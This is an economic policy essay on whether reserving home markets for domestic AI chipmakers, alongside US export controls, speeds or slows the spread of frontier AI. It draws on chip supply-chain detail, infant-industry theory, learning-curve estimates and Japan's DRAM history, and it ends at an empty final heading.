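# Do Protected Domestic AI Chip Industries Speed or Slow the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities?

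## AI chips, reserved markets and the spread of frontier AI

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. America's Nvidia designs the best-known ones, its graphics processing units (GPUs), and China's Huawei sells a rival line called Ascend. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, takes tens of thousands of these chips, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Serving the finished model to users takes more.

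Few firms can make the chips used for frontier AI, and some governments want an industry of their own. One way to foster it is to reserve the home market for domestic producers, as China has increasingly done since 2025. This is a form of infant-industry protection, in which the state shelters a young industry that cannot yet match foreign rivals but might in time. For AI chips, the policy redirects orders from the firms that build AI models, so it can hold back a country's AI developers while helping its chipmakers. Whether frontier AI then spreads sooner or later depends on which of these effects is larger, and on how much the spread of AI depends on domestic chips at all.

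### Who makes an AI chip, and how

Engineers at a design company lay out a chip's circuits with software that comes mostly from two American firms, Cadence and Synopsys, and the German firm Siemens EDA. Many design companies, including Nvidia, own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) dates the foundry business to the founding of Taiwan's TSMC in 1987 and puts the cost of a leading-edge factory today above $20 billion. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC handles about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. China's leading foundry is SMIC.

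A foundry prints circuits onto silicon wafers with light. Finer patterns fit more transistors on each square millimetre, so each chip can do more arithmetic. The newest printing machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and China cannot buy them. A foundry with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can still print fairly fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows production and raises costs. ASML, three American companies and one Japanese company dominate the market for the rest of the factory equipment.

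A foundry's yield, the share of its dies (individual pieces of silicon) that work, falls steeply as the dies get larger. If defects are spread evenly across a wafer, yield is roughly e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives an example based on a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of those chips worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies, about the size of the largest AI dies, would work at the same defect density.

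High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the leading chip designers. HBM has become the most expensive part of the chip. By the end of 2025 it made up about two-thirds of component costs at the four largest US designers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging then joins the memory to the processor. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin silicon layer with much denser wiring than a circuit board. Packaging also gets around the limit on die size by joining several dies in one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of memory.

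A shortage of any one part holds up the whole chip. Economists call the input or condition that currently limits output the binding constraint, and easing any other does not raise output. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Epoch AI concludes from this that packaging and memory were holding production back. Protection that guarantees a chipmaker customers therefore does little, at least at first, if the chipmaker cannot get memory.

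The finished chip also needs software that lets programmers use it. Nvidia released its system, CUDA, in 2007 and offers it for free, but restricts it to Nvidia hardware. Most AI developers now write in a higher-level framework such as PyTorch, and CUDA translates their code for the chip. McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains that developers who leave CUDA usually have to rewrite large parts of their code and give up finely tuned libraries and a large community that has already encountered the same bugs. Huawei's counterpart is CANN, along with an adapter that runs PyTorch code on Ascend chips. In mid-2026, Bruegel's *Stack battles* still described CANN as maturing and less user-friendly than CUDA.

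The earliest benefit of reserved customers could plausibly be better software. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which developers who use Ascend chips intensively expose faults, Huawei fixes them, and the improved software attracts more developers. It also says the loop is at an early stage and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

### Adding up unlike chips

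Counting chips says little when one does several times the work of another. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it this way:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them come to 2.3 million H100e.

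H100e is a measure on paper and can mislead in both directions. Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100, yet its memory bandwidth is comparable, so H100e understates its performance on tasks limited mainly by memory. H100e can also overstate the performance of chips with immature software. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, found that switching the program used to serve models on the same type of Nvidia rack raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip. Small differences in H100e therefore mean little, though a five- or tenfold difference is usually significant.

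### What counts as reserved demand

Reserved demand means domestic purchases that the state sets aside for national producers. The state can ban foreign chips, set a quota for domestic ones, write a preference for them into procurement rules, or make a subsidy conditional on buying them.

A ban on buying from one foreign supplier reserves a market for domestic firms only if buyers cannot switch to another foreign supplier. In 2023 China barred companies in key infrastructure projects from buying Micron's memory chips. Bown and Wang point out that the ban implicitly favoured Samsung and SK Hynix, which are also foreign.

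An ordinary subsidy supports producers without restricting what buyers can purchase. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 offers $39 billion for building and equipping factories in the United States, but American firms may still buy their chips elsewhere. A tariff makes foreign chips more expensive but doesn't ban them. After the United States put a 25% tariff on Chinese semiconductors in 2018, the volume of those imports fell by roughly half over three years. *Tradeable Import Certificates* (2025) describes drawbacks of trade barriers, citing evidence that sharp swings in tariffs deter investment and theoretical work in which quotas set off trade wars.

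Foreign export controls are easy to confuse with protection because they have a similar effect on domestic chipmakers. When the US government forbids Nvidia to sell its best chips in China, Chinese chipmakers lose their strongest competitor at home, much as if the Chinese government had kept it out. Bown and Wang noted in 2024 that many Chinese companies that used to buy from US firms now had a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Bruegel says Chinese incentives and US controls together create "a captive market".

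But a government that reserves its own market normally lets its chipmakers keep importing whatever they need, whereas the US and allied controls also cover EUV machines, HBM and technical help. The technical help matters because it gave Chinese firms know-how. Before October 2022, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), foreign toolmakers trained Chinese customers, advised on factory planning and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for them. Later controls cut off much of this help for advanced chips. Foreign controls can therefore protect an infant industry from competition while depriving it of what it needs to develop. CSIS concludes that they have "both helped and hindered" Chinese firms, at different times and in different ways.

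### Three outcomes under one word

Discussions of AI "diffusion" conflate three outcomes. The first is domestic hardware, meaning the quality and quantity of the chips a country makes. The second is compute, the computing power available to the country's AI developers, whoever made the chips. The third is the worldwide spread of capabilities, which can be measured by the capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading developer and its appearance elsewhere.

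A hypothetical example shows how protection can raise domestic chip output while reducing the compute developers gain. Suppose a country's developers buy 100,000 AI chips a year. Each foreign chip provides 1 H100e, and each domestic chip, at a similar price, provides 0.5. Without protection, developers buy 90,000 foreign chips and 10,000 domestic ones, for a total of 95,000 H100e. The government then reserves the whole market for domestic chips. Domestic producers expand as fast as they can and sell 60,000 chips. Domestic output rises sixfold, from 5,000 to 30,000 H100e, but the compute developers gain that year falls by more than two-thirds, from 95,000 to 30,000 H100e.

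Real developers can soften such a loss by renting GPUs abroad. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), export controls do not stop most users in a restricted country from renting GPUs in foreign data centres. A rule about domestic purchases need not stop them either. The compute that developers use can therefore differ widely from the compute they own, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the two as separate quantities.

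AI capabilities depend even less on a domestic chip industry. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, a version made to comply with earlier US rules. Those models raised China's standing in AI without any Chinese-made chips. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so developers in countries with no chip industry can run them.

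*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, July 2025) judged that US controls had badly slowed Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese firms from building much AI infrastructure abroad, but had not seriously slowed improvement in Chinese models. The article relied on benchmark scores for its conclusion about models and acknowledged that a growing gap in chips might yet change that conclusion.

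### Four situations to compare

Foreign export controls and a reserved home market can each exist without the other, so there are four possible cases. The table continues the invented example. In it, export controls limit the foreign seller to a weakened chip worth 0.3 H100e and cut home producers off from foreign memory, which limits them to 20,000 chips a year.

| Situation | Foreign sellers | Home buyers | Home-made output (H100e) | Compute gained by developers (H100e) |
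|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sell freely | Choose freely | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| B | Face US export controls | Choose freely | 10,000 | 34,000 |
| C | Sell freely | Must buy home-made | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| D | Face US export controls | Must buy home-made | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The effect of reservation is the difference between C and A where no controls exist, and between D and B where they do. In the example, reservation without controls adds 25,000 H100e of home-made output. With controls, it adds none, because home producers already sell every chip they can make, and developers lose the 24,000 H100e of weakened foreign chips they would otherwise have bought. Someone who compared D with A would see home output double and might attribute the increase to reservation, although the controls caused all of it.

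These results depend on the figures chosen. If the weakened foreign chip were better than the home-made one, buyers in situation B would choose the foreign chip, and reserving the market would then shift sales to home producers. Looking at a single year also leaves out learning-by-doing, the fall in cost or rise in quality that comes from accumulated production, which is the main hope behind protection.

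People often skip from A to D in public arguments. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called US export control "a failure" and cited a fall in the company's Chinese market share from 95% to 50% in four years. Axios (2025) reported the remark and added that Beijing had been encouraging the switch to home-made chips. Quartz printed a fuller version of the quotation, in which Huang said the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to speed up. In 2026 Huang said that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero and that the policy had "largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*. Nvidia's obvious interest in selling to China does not make his argument wrong, but he counts Chinese government support as an effect of American policy, which is a flaw.

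That could be defended if China had reserved its market only because of the controls, but CSIS gives reasons to doubt this. China called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as early as 2006 and set numerical targets for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment in 2015, before the modern controls began. CSIS grants that the controls strengthened China's wish for independence, but that does not mean they sped up its progress. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* has a different emphasis, arguing that the controls' main effect was to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment and products. Both views can be true, since Chinese factories may adopt Chinese tools faster while the tools themselves improve no faster than before.

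The history of AI chips does not include a clear example of each of the four situations. China has moved from something like B towards D, but Washington tightened its controls in 2023 and extended them to HBM in December 2024, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two policies. C has no clear example in AI chips, because the US controls were already in force when China began to reserve demand in earnest. Evidence on reservation by itself has to come from other industries, in which a government reserved home customers for its own producers while foreign firms were still willing to sell those producers machines, parts and know-how.

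## When protecting a young industry works in theory

Supporters of protection argue that a country may make something badly only because it started late. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, argued this in his 1791 *Report on Manufactures*, and the German economist Friedrich List developed the idea half a century later. Shafaeddin's *What Did Frederick List Actually Say?* explains that List recommended protecting selected industries and did not oppose international trade or export growth.

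John Stuart Mill, otherwise a free trader, accepted the argument for protecting young industries in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). In a passage that The Spectator reprinted in *Mill and Protection* (1906), he wrote that one country's lead in an industry "often only arises from having begun it sooner". He would allow a protective duty only if it was temporary and the industry suited the country.

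### Mill's test and Bastable's

An industry passes Mill's test if it can eventually survive without protection. Such an industry may still never repay what the country spent on protecting it, so the economist Charles Francis Bastable added the condition that the later gains must exceed the total cost of protection. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) treats the two conditions together as the Mill–Bastable test.

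Suppose protection costs a country's chip buyers $2 billion a year for five years, and the mature industry then saves them $0.5 billion a year. At a discount rate of 4%, the cost has a present value of $8.9 billion. If the savings last forever, their present value is $10.3 billion and the industry passes Bastable's test. If a new kind of chip ends the savings after ten years, their present value is $3.3 billion and the industry fails, even though it passes Mill's test because it no longer needs help. AI chips, which go out of date within a few years, look more like the ten-year case.

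Protection may also only make an industry appear sooner. Irwin (2000), in *Did Late Nineteenth Century U.S. Tariffs Promote Infant Industries?*, studied American tinplate, which flourished after Congress protected it in 1890. In Irwin's simulation without the tariff, domestic production still began, but about a decade later. The benefit of such a tariff is then about ten extra years of domestic production, which is worth much less than a whole industry.

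### Who keeps the learning

An industry can pass both tests and still not need government help. A firm that expects five years of losses and then larger profits can bear the losses itself, as start-ups do. Murray Kemp made this point in 1960. On Kemp's reasoning, protection is justified only if other firms also learn from a firm's early production without paying for it. Economists call such learning "external" to the firm. The firm bears all the early losses but collects only part of the benefit, so it produces too little. Sidgwick had already recognized, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, that a nation might gain from an industry even if no private investor could expect to recover the start-up costs.

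In 1969 the trade economist Robert Baldwin argued that a tariff is not justified even when other firms benefit from what one firm learns. The economist Arvind Panagariya calls this the last very important contribution to the debate in The 1991 Project's *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade*. Pack and Saggi review Baldwin's objections and the usual replies in *Is There a Case for Industrial Policy?* (2006).

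One objection to protection is that if later profits outweigh early losses, investors should be willing to fund the losses. Defenders of protection reply that investors cannot tell which industries will succeed. Pack and Saggi doubt that a firm that has not yet made anything knows its prospects better than people who finance such projects for a living. They concede that investors have often been badly wrong, and that the banks in some Asian countries needed as much improvement as the factories. But in that case the government should fix the banks, which a tariff does not do.

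Baldwin also questioned how much knowledge leaks between firms. Firms can often keep what they learn to themselves, and if there are only a few of them, they can bargain over it. Where knowledge does leak, a firm still has little reason to go first under a tariff, because the tariff raises the price every home producer can charge, including those that waited and copied. Pack and Saggi favor paying the early entrants that create the knowledge, though they admit that officials would have to guess which discoveries will matter.

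These objections weaken the case for some parts of an AI chip industry more than others. A company such as Huawei, which designs chips and writes the software for them, can keep much of what it learns to itself. Know-how about factory equipment probably spreads to more companies, because a toolmaker's engineers work with many foundries. Kemp's reasoning is therefore a stronger argument for helping toolmakers than for helping a dominant chip designer.

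Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) note in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* that national security and the risk of depending on a few suppliers may also justify support, even when none of what firms learn spreads to other firms. Such support works like insurance, which a government can rationally buy even if it never pays out. But the government should not count on getting the money back through cheaper chips.

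### Quota, tariff or subsidy

Melitz's model is generous to protection. Every home firm learns at once from every other home firm, and nothing that they learn crosses the border. The foreign industry is mature and its costs stay constant. Even so, protection is not always worthwhile, because the country has to pay what Melitz calls the fixed learning cost:

fixed learning cost = ∫₀^Q̄ [c(Q) − c̄] dQ

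c(Q) is the unit cost once the industry has made Q units in total, c̄ is the lowest unit cost it will reach, and Q̄ is the total output at which learning stops. If discounting is negligible, the sum depends only on the learning curve, not on which policy the government uses. A high starting cost or slow learning makes the sum larger.

The benefit of protection depends on how much the domestic product differs from the foreign one. If both end up costing the same and buyers see no difference between them, the country has paid to learn to make something it could already import. In Melitz's model, a Huawei chip that only matched an Nvidia chip in price and performance would give Chinese buyers no extra value. It would be worth more to them if Nvidia might one day be unable to sell to them, but the model omits that risk.

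When protection is worthwhile, the best tool in the model is a subsidy that shrinks as domestic costs fall. Unlike a tariff, a subsidy raises domestic production without making foreign goods more expensive. But governments find it hard to keep adjusting either one, and a fixed tariff gives too little protection at first and too much later.

The protection from a fixed import quota can decline without further government action. The government sets the quota at the quantity of foreign goods that buyers will want once the home industry has matured, which doesn't require knowing how fast the industry learns. While home goods are expensive, buyers want more imports than the quota allows, so it protects strongly. As home costs fall, the quota restricts imports less, and eventually not at all. In Melitz's model, some fixed quota is always better than any fixed tariff, and a fixed quota can even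 be better than a fixed subsidy. Melitz grants that quotas usually raise less revenue than tariffs and weaken competition when home firms have market power. The loss of competition could be serious for AI chips, since any country has only a handful of designers.

An outright ban is a quota of zero, and it lacks the main advantage of Melitz's quota. Some buyers would still want foreign chips after the home industry had matured, so the ban would keep restricting them.

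### Closing a cost gap

Learning-by-doing usually follows a curve of this form:

c(Q) = c₁·Q^(−b)

The first unit costs c₁, and b sets how quickly unit cost falls as cumulative output Q grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies unit cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 22%, each doubling reduces unit cost to 78% of its previous level, and b is about 0.36.

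If a home chipmaker's unit cost is three times its foreign rival's and falls 22% with each doubling of cumulative output, the home firm needs about 4.4 doublings to match the rival's current cost (0.78^4.4 ≈ 1/3). Assuming the rival's cost stays the same, the home firm has to raise its cumulative output to about 21 times the starting level (2^4.4 ≈ 21).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the home firm has made 100,000 chips and that each now costs it $30,000 to make, against $10,000 for the rival. It must make about two million more to match the rival's cost. The extra cost of those chips totals roughly $8.3 billion, or about $4,000 a chip. That total is the fixed learning cost in Melitz's sense, if the home firm stops learning once it matches the rival's cost.

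Real rivals keep producing. If both firms learn at 22%, the ratio of their costs is

home cost ÷ rival's cost = 3 × 0.78^(home doublings − rival's doublings)

The home firm closes the cost gap only if it doubles its total output more times than its rival does. If the rival doubles its total once while the home firm is catching up, the home firm needs 5.4 doublings, or 43 times its starting total. If the rival doubles twice, the home firm needs 86 times its starting total. If both double every year, both firms' costs fall, but the home firm's costs stay three times as high as the rival's.

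The home firm's one advantage is that it starts from a small total, so it can double that total by making another 100,000 chips. A rival on the same curve with a third of the cost has already made about 2.1 million and has to make as many again to double. Reserved demand could help the home firm grow faster in percentage terms. It may also slow the rival by taking away sales, but only slightly if the rival has plenty of customers elsewhere.

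### What the chip data show

For years the semiconductor industry's rule of thumb was a learning rate of 28%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced this figure to an estimate based on average prices and output for 1964–75 that did not account for anything else that affects prices. Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman nevertheless used the 28% rate in a well-known simulation of Japan's closed memory chip market.

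Irwin and Klenow had better data, covering quarterly shipments by 32 firms and average prices from 1974 to 1992 for seven generations of DRAM, the type of memory die used in HBM. They had no firm-level costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, assuming that each firm chose its output in light of its rivals' output. Costs fell by about 20% on average with each doubling of experience. Much of this kind of learning comes from improved yield. As much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and that share can later drop below 10%.

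Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another firm, regardless of whether the other firm was in the same country. Because the rest of the world typically made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, a firm gained more overall from others' production than from its own. They conclude that a country that subsidises its own chipmakers partly subsidises other countries' chipmakers too.

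Goldberg and colleagues studied foundries instead. They used 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body, which asks chip designers about the wafers they buy. The responses cover 2004 to 2019 and exclude memory. The survey records a foundry's country but not its name, so the researchers treated each country as one producer.

Their central estimate is a learning rate of 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4% to 27.9%. In the example above, the output needed is about 70 times the starting total at the low end of that interval and about 10 times at the high end. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as experience. When they counted only a foundry's own output of the same technology, the rate was 4.5%. Adding the foundry's output of other technologies raised it to 12.4%, and adding foreign foundries' output raised it to 22.3%.

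The evidence for learning across borders is indirect. Foundries in countries that adopted a technology late, including China, entered at lower prices than the pioneers. Goldberg and colleagues take this as a sign that latecomers had learned from earlier producers. They account for differences in wages and for constant subsidies, but cannot rule out temporary subsidies at the start. Such subsidies are less likely to be the full explanation because the same price pattern appears in several countries. I think the direction of the result is fairly solid, but its size is much less certain.

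Because of these spillovers, a foundry that doubles its own output cuts its cost by less than 22%. The 22% applies to a doubling of its total experience, which includes a share of other foundries' output. Suppose a foundry has made 5 million wafers with a technology in which foreign foundries have made 100 million. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that a foreign wafer adds about 0.14 times as much experience as one of the foundry's own. Leaving aside its other products, the foundry therefore has experience equivalent to about 19 million wafers. Doubling its own output would raise that to 24 million and cut its cost by about 8%. If it had learned nothing from abroad, doubling would cut its cost by the full 22%, but its cost would start about 60% higher.

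Export controls that block know-how push a country towards that second position, where it learns more from its own production and has further to go. Goldberg and colleagues stress that learning across borders is "neither automatic nor inevitable", because firms can refuse to share knowledge. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

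The two papers differ on whether experience with one kind of chip helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable carry-over between DRAM generations in only two of seven cases. Goldberg and colleagues found that a foundry learns roughly 18% as much about a technology from making a wafer with a different technology as from making one with the technology itself. Both findings could be right, because Irwin and Klenow studied memory and counted only experience with the immediately preceding generation, while Goldberg and colleagues studied other chips and counted everything a foundry made. An AI chip needs both a processor and memory, so experience may carry over better for one part than for the other.

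How much experience carries over from one chip generation to the next matters because the frontier keeps moving. If little carries over, newcomers get a fresh chance with each generation. Seven firms entered the DRAM market at the 64K generation without experience of the previous one, while five left. But protection then has to recover its costs within a single product cycle, which Irwin and Klenow put at three to five years. If a lot carries over, protection today also makes tomorrow's chips cheaper. But the leader's experience carries over too (Goldberg and colleagues give TSMC as an example), so a follower that catches up on an old generation may fall behind again on the new one.

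### When output cannot grow

The argument so far assumes that the protected firm can increase production. Goldberg and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which support lowers prices, lower prices bring more orders, and the extra production lowers the next period's costs. If a chipmaker already sells everything it can make, as in the earlier example of home producers short of memory, reserving demand for it adds no units and therefore no learning-by-doing.

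Fixed output also makes the remaining learning very slow. A firm that has made one year's worth of chips and keeps producing at the same rate needs one more year to double its total, then two years to double it again, then four, then eight. The firm would need about 20 years to reach the 21-fold increase in the example.

The published learning rates come from more favourable conditions. Irwin and Klenow's method works only if firms can choose their output freely. They thought this assumption reasonable for DRAM because semiconductor factories ran at only 43% to 78% of capacity between 1978 and 1992. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what extra demand does when a scarce input limits output.

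Defenders of reserved demand can reasonably argue that a chipmaker without foreign rivals can charge more for the same number of chips and spend the profit on research. Hatch and Mowery (1998) found in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that the learning curve comes from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, not just from volume. Engineers with a bigger budget might therefore get more working chips out of the same number of wafers. However, the extra processors will sit unused if memory is the scarce input, and a research grant could pay for the same work without depriving AI developers of foreign chips.

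Another reply is that the limit on output need not last. A memory maker or toolmaker may invest in new capacity if it can count on customers for the next decade. A chipmaker that sells out today cannot be sure of doing so in five years, especially if the United States relaxes its export controls and Nvidia returns. Reserving demand for domestic firms reduces that risk. This seems the strongest of the replies, but it works only if domestic firms can learn to make the scarce input. Even then, new factories take years to build.

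Captive users may also improve a chip's software, through the feedback loop that Epoch AI describes, even if the chipmaker produces no more chips. The loop depends on who the users are, so reservation helps if it moves a fixed supply of chips from undemanding buyers to leading AI laboratories. It changes little if the same customers would have bought the chips anyway. Laboratories that can rent Nvidia chips abroad may also keep their hardest work there and use the domestic chips for simpler jobs.

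### Protection that never ends

Mill's test requires the government to withdraw protection eventually, and governments often don't. The British economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1937 that protected infants "never cease to need protection" (quoted in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2023). Robbins seems to have overstated the point, since American tinplate producers would in time have managed without the tariff. But Mill came to share the worry, and he withdrew his support for protective duties after protectionists in the Australian colony of Victoria used his famous passage for their own ends. According to a letter in The Spectator (1911), his reasons were practical and he never gave up the theory.

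Protection is hard to end at the right time, partly because a protected firm knows its own costs better than officials do. If protection ends when the firm becomes competitive, the firm has a reason to look uncompetitive. It can also use its money and employees to lobby for continued protection. Melitz's quota avoids some of these problems because its effect fades without anyone having to repeal it. Sales abroad are another check on whether a firm is competitive, since a government cannot reserve foreign customers for its own firms.

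But investors will build a memory factory to supply a reserved market only if they believe the market will stay reserved, so a government that promises to end protection soon gives up much of the benefit. Security concerns make an end date even harder to set, because a government that protects its chipmakers on the grounds that foreign suppliers might cut it off can keep giving that reason however good the domestic chips become.

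## Japan's closed home market and the rise of its memory chips

Japan comes closest to situation C, in which domestic buyers favour domestic goods while foreign firms are still willing to sell. From the 1950s the Japanese government limited chip imports, but Japanese firms kept buying American know-how.

The industry's great success was DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. Each generation stored four times as many bits as the last and was named for its capacity, so a 16K chip stored about 16,000 bits. Baldwin and Krugman (1986) report in *Market Access and International Competition* that Japanese firms sold the 4K generation only at home, exported the 16K on a large scale, and became the dominant producers of the 64K. By 1986 they made roughly three-quarters of the world's DRAM. Economists still disagree about how much of this success Japan owed to its closed market.

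### From licences to exports

Japanese firms began making semiconductors in the 1950s, but they needed permission from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to license foreign technology. Once MITI approved a licence, the government guaranteed the payments. Goldberg and colleagues explain that the guarantee mattered because Japan had spent two decades largely cut off from the world economy and few Western companies knew its firms. The approval process also gave MITI leverage over the terms, because an American patent holder had to satisfy a single ministry and could not simply play Japanese bidders off against each other. The government forced changes that favoured the Japanese side in 40% of the cases submitted for approval.

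The bargaining worked partly because American firms were willing to make deals. US antitrust policy made some of the technology available, and Japan was an American ally.

The Japanese government restricted imports of integrated circuits and foreign investment in the industry. Texas Instruments, which held important patents, got permission to manufacture in Japan only in 1968, through a joint venture with Sony. The state telephone company, NTT, bought its equipment from a small group of domestic suppliers that included NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi. These firms also made chips, so NTT's orders gave them steady demand.

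Japan lifted most of its formal restrictions in the mid-1970s, under American pressure, but American firms still sold little there. Baldwin and Krugman estimate that US firms supplied 88% of the 16K chips sold in the United States and 72% of those sold in third countries, mainly in Europe, but only 13% in Japan. The chips were nearly interchangeable and cheap to ship, so buyers' preferences seem unlikely to explain why the American share was so much lower in Japan than in Europe.

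American chipmakers blamed the closure of Japan's market on the structure of its industry. The large electronics companies that made Japan's chips were also its main chip buyers, and they bought mostly from one another. The Americans said the government tacitly encouraged this. Baldwin and Krugman write that they cannot tell how much of the closure the government caused. Japan after the mid-1970s is therefore a doubtful example of reserved demand.

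In 1976 the government also began the Very Large Scale Integration (VLSI) project, a four-year research programme with the leading chipmakers. According to Bown and Wang, it was meant to pool resources so that the firms did not all pay for the same research. Baldwin and Krugman call the government's financial support modest. The project fits the theory fairly well, because the basic techniques behind a new generation of chips are hard for any one firm to keep secret. Firms even photographed and enlarged their rivals' chips to see how the circuits were laid out. The project probably did little for the 16K chip, which was already on the market in 1976, but it could have done more for the 64K and later generations.

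### Import protection as export promotion

Krugman showed in a 1984 paper, "Import protection as export promotion", that keeping out imports can increase a country's exports when a firm's costs fall as it produces more. In conventional trade theory, protection tends to reduce exports because it draws workers and capital away from export industries. In Krugman's model, a closed home market guarantees a domestic firm extra sales. The extra output lowers the cost of making one more chip, so the firm can charge less abroad and win customers there, which lowers its costs further. Its foreign rival loses output, so the rival's costs rise and it becomes less competitive in every market.

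The effect can be large when the home market takes most of a firm's output. In Baldwin and Krugman's data, a typical large Japanese producer sold about 70% of its 16K chips at home. With the learning curve they use, a firm that lost all its home sales but kept all its exports would have had unit costs nearly 40% higher. At that cost, it would have lost much of its export business too.

### Simulating the 16K chip

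Baldwin and Krugman built their simulation, published in final form in 1988, to estimate what would have happened if Japan's market had been open. It covers one generation of memory chips, the 16K, and they fitted it to prices and sales from 1978 to 1983.

In the model each firm chooses its capacity, K, when the generation begins and cannot change it later. Capacity is the number of batches of chips the firm can process in each period. The yield starts low and improves with the number of batches the firm has made:

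working chips per batch after t periods = (K × t)^θ

The firm makes K batches each period, so its output is K^(1+θ) × t^θ. Baldwin and Krugman set θ at 0.39. A firm with twice the capacity of its rival therefore makes about 2.6 times as many working chips, and each one costs about 24% less.

They chose this set-up because the simplest learning-curve model failed badly. In that model, a firm sets its price with its eventual low cost in mind, so the price stays level throughout the generation if demand does not change. But the actual price of a 16K chip fell from $8.53 in 1978 to $2.06 in 1981. In the yield model, firms keep their factories running and sell whatever they produce, so output rises and the price falls.

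The value of θ comes from the 28% figure mentioned earlier, but Baldwin and Krugman used 0.28 as the exponent b of the learning curve, not as the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output. Costs in their model fall by only about 18% per doubling (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82), slightly less than the 20% that Irwin and Klenow later estimated. The model's results therefore do not come from assuming unusually fast learning.

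The other main inputs are a transport cost of 5% and a demand elasticity of 1.8, so a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 1.8%. Baldwin and Krugman modeled the industry as six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones, and treated the United States and the rest of the world as one market. They had no data on costs, so they estimated them from prices by assuming that every firm broke even. At equal output, Japanese firms would have had costs about 6% higher than American firms. But each Japanese firm made more chips, which lowered its cost of making one more chip to $1.04, compared with $1.05 for an American firm.

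To match the market shares, Baldwin and Krugman also had to specify how cautious each firm was about selling more. They expressed this as a conjectural variation, the number of extra chips a firm expects to reach the market, from all sellers combined, when it sells one more. A value of 1 means the firm expects rivals not to react. A higher value means it expects them to sell more too, which would push down the price, so it holds back. The values that fit were 3.8 for American firms at home, 1.8 for Japanese firms at home, and 7.3 for Japanese firms in the American market.

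Baldwin and Krugman could not tell from the data how cautious American firms were in Japan, because caution and trade barriers would both have reduced their sales, so they assumed the firms were as cautious there as at home. On that assumption, and with each of the six American firms holding only about 2% of the Japanese market, selling one more chip in Japan would have brought a firm about $1.41 and cost it about $1.11 to make and deliver. Firms would not normally pass up such a profit, so Baldwin and Krugman attributed the gap in their model to a hidden barrier equal to a 26% tariff.

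Baldwin and Krugman then removed the tariff and let firms enter or leave until no more could profitably do so.

| | Closed Japanese market | Open Japanese market |
|---|---|---|
| American firms | 6 | 7 |
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 |
| Average price in the US | $1.47 | $1.30 |
| Average price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 |
| US welfare | 1,652 | 1,829 |
| Japanese welfare | 698 | 739 |

In this model, Japanese firms need protection both to survive at home and to export. With the market open, American firms take sales in Japan. This raises Japanese firms' costs, and they lose more sales until none of them can make a profit and the industry disappears. Japan's exports of 16K chips fall to zero.

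Yet opening the market raises welfare by about 6% in Japan and 11% in the United States, mostly because prices fall. Welfare in the table means the benefit to chip buyers beyond what they paid, plus chipmakers' profits. Baldwin and Krugman conclude that Japan's policy hurt American producers only by hurting Japanese buyers as well.

They also simulated a trade war in which each country puts a 100% tariff on the other's chips, and found that both lose. American welfare is about 1% below the closed-market case, and prices rise much more in Japan because its smaller market leaves its firms with higher costs.

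### How far to trust the simulation

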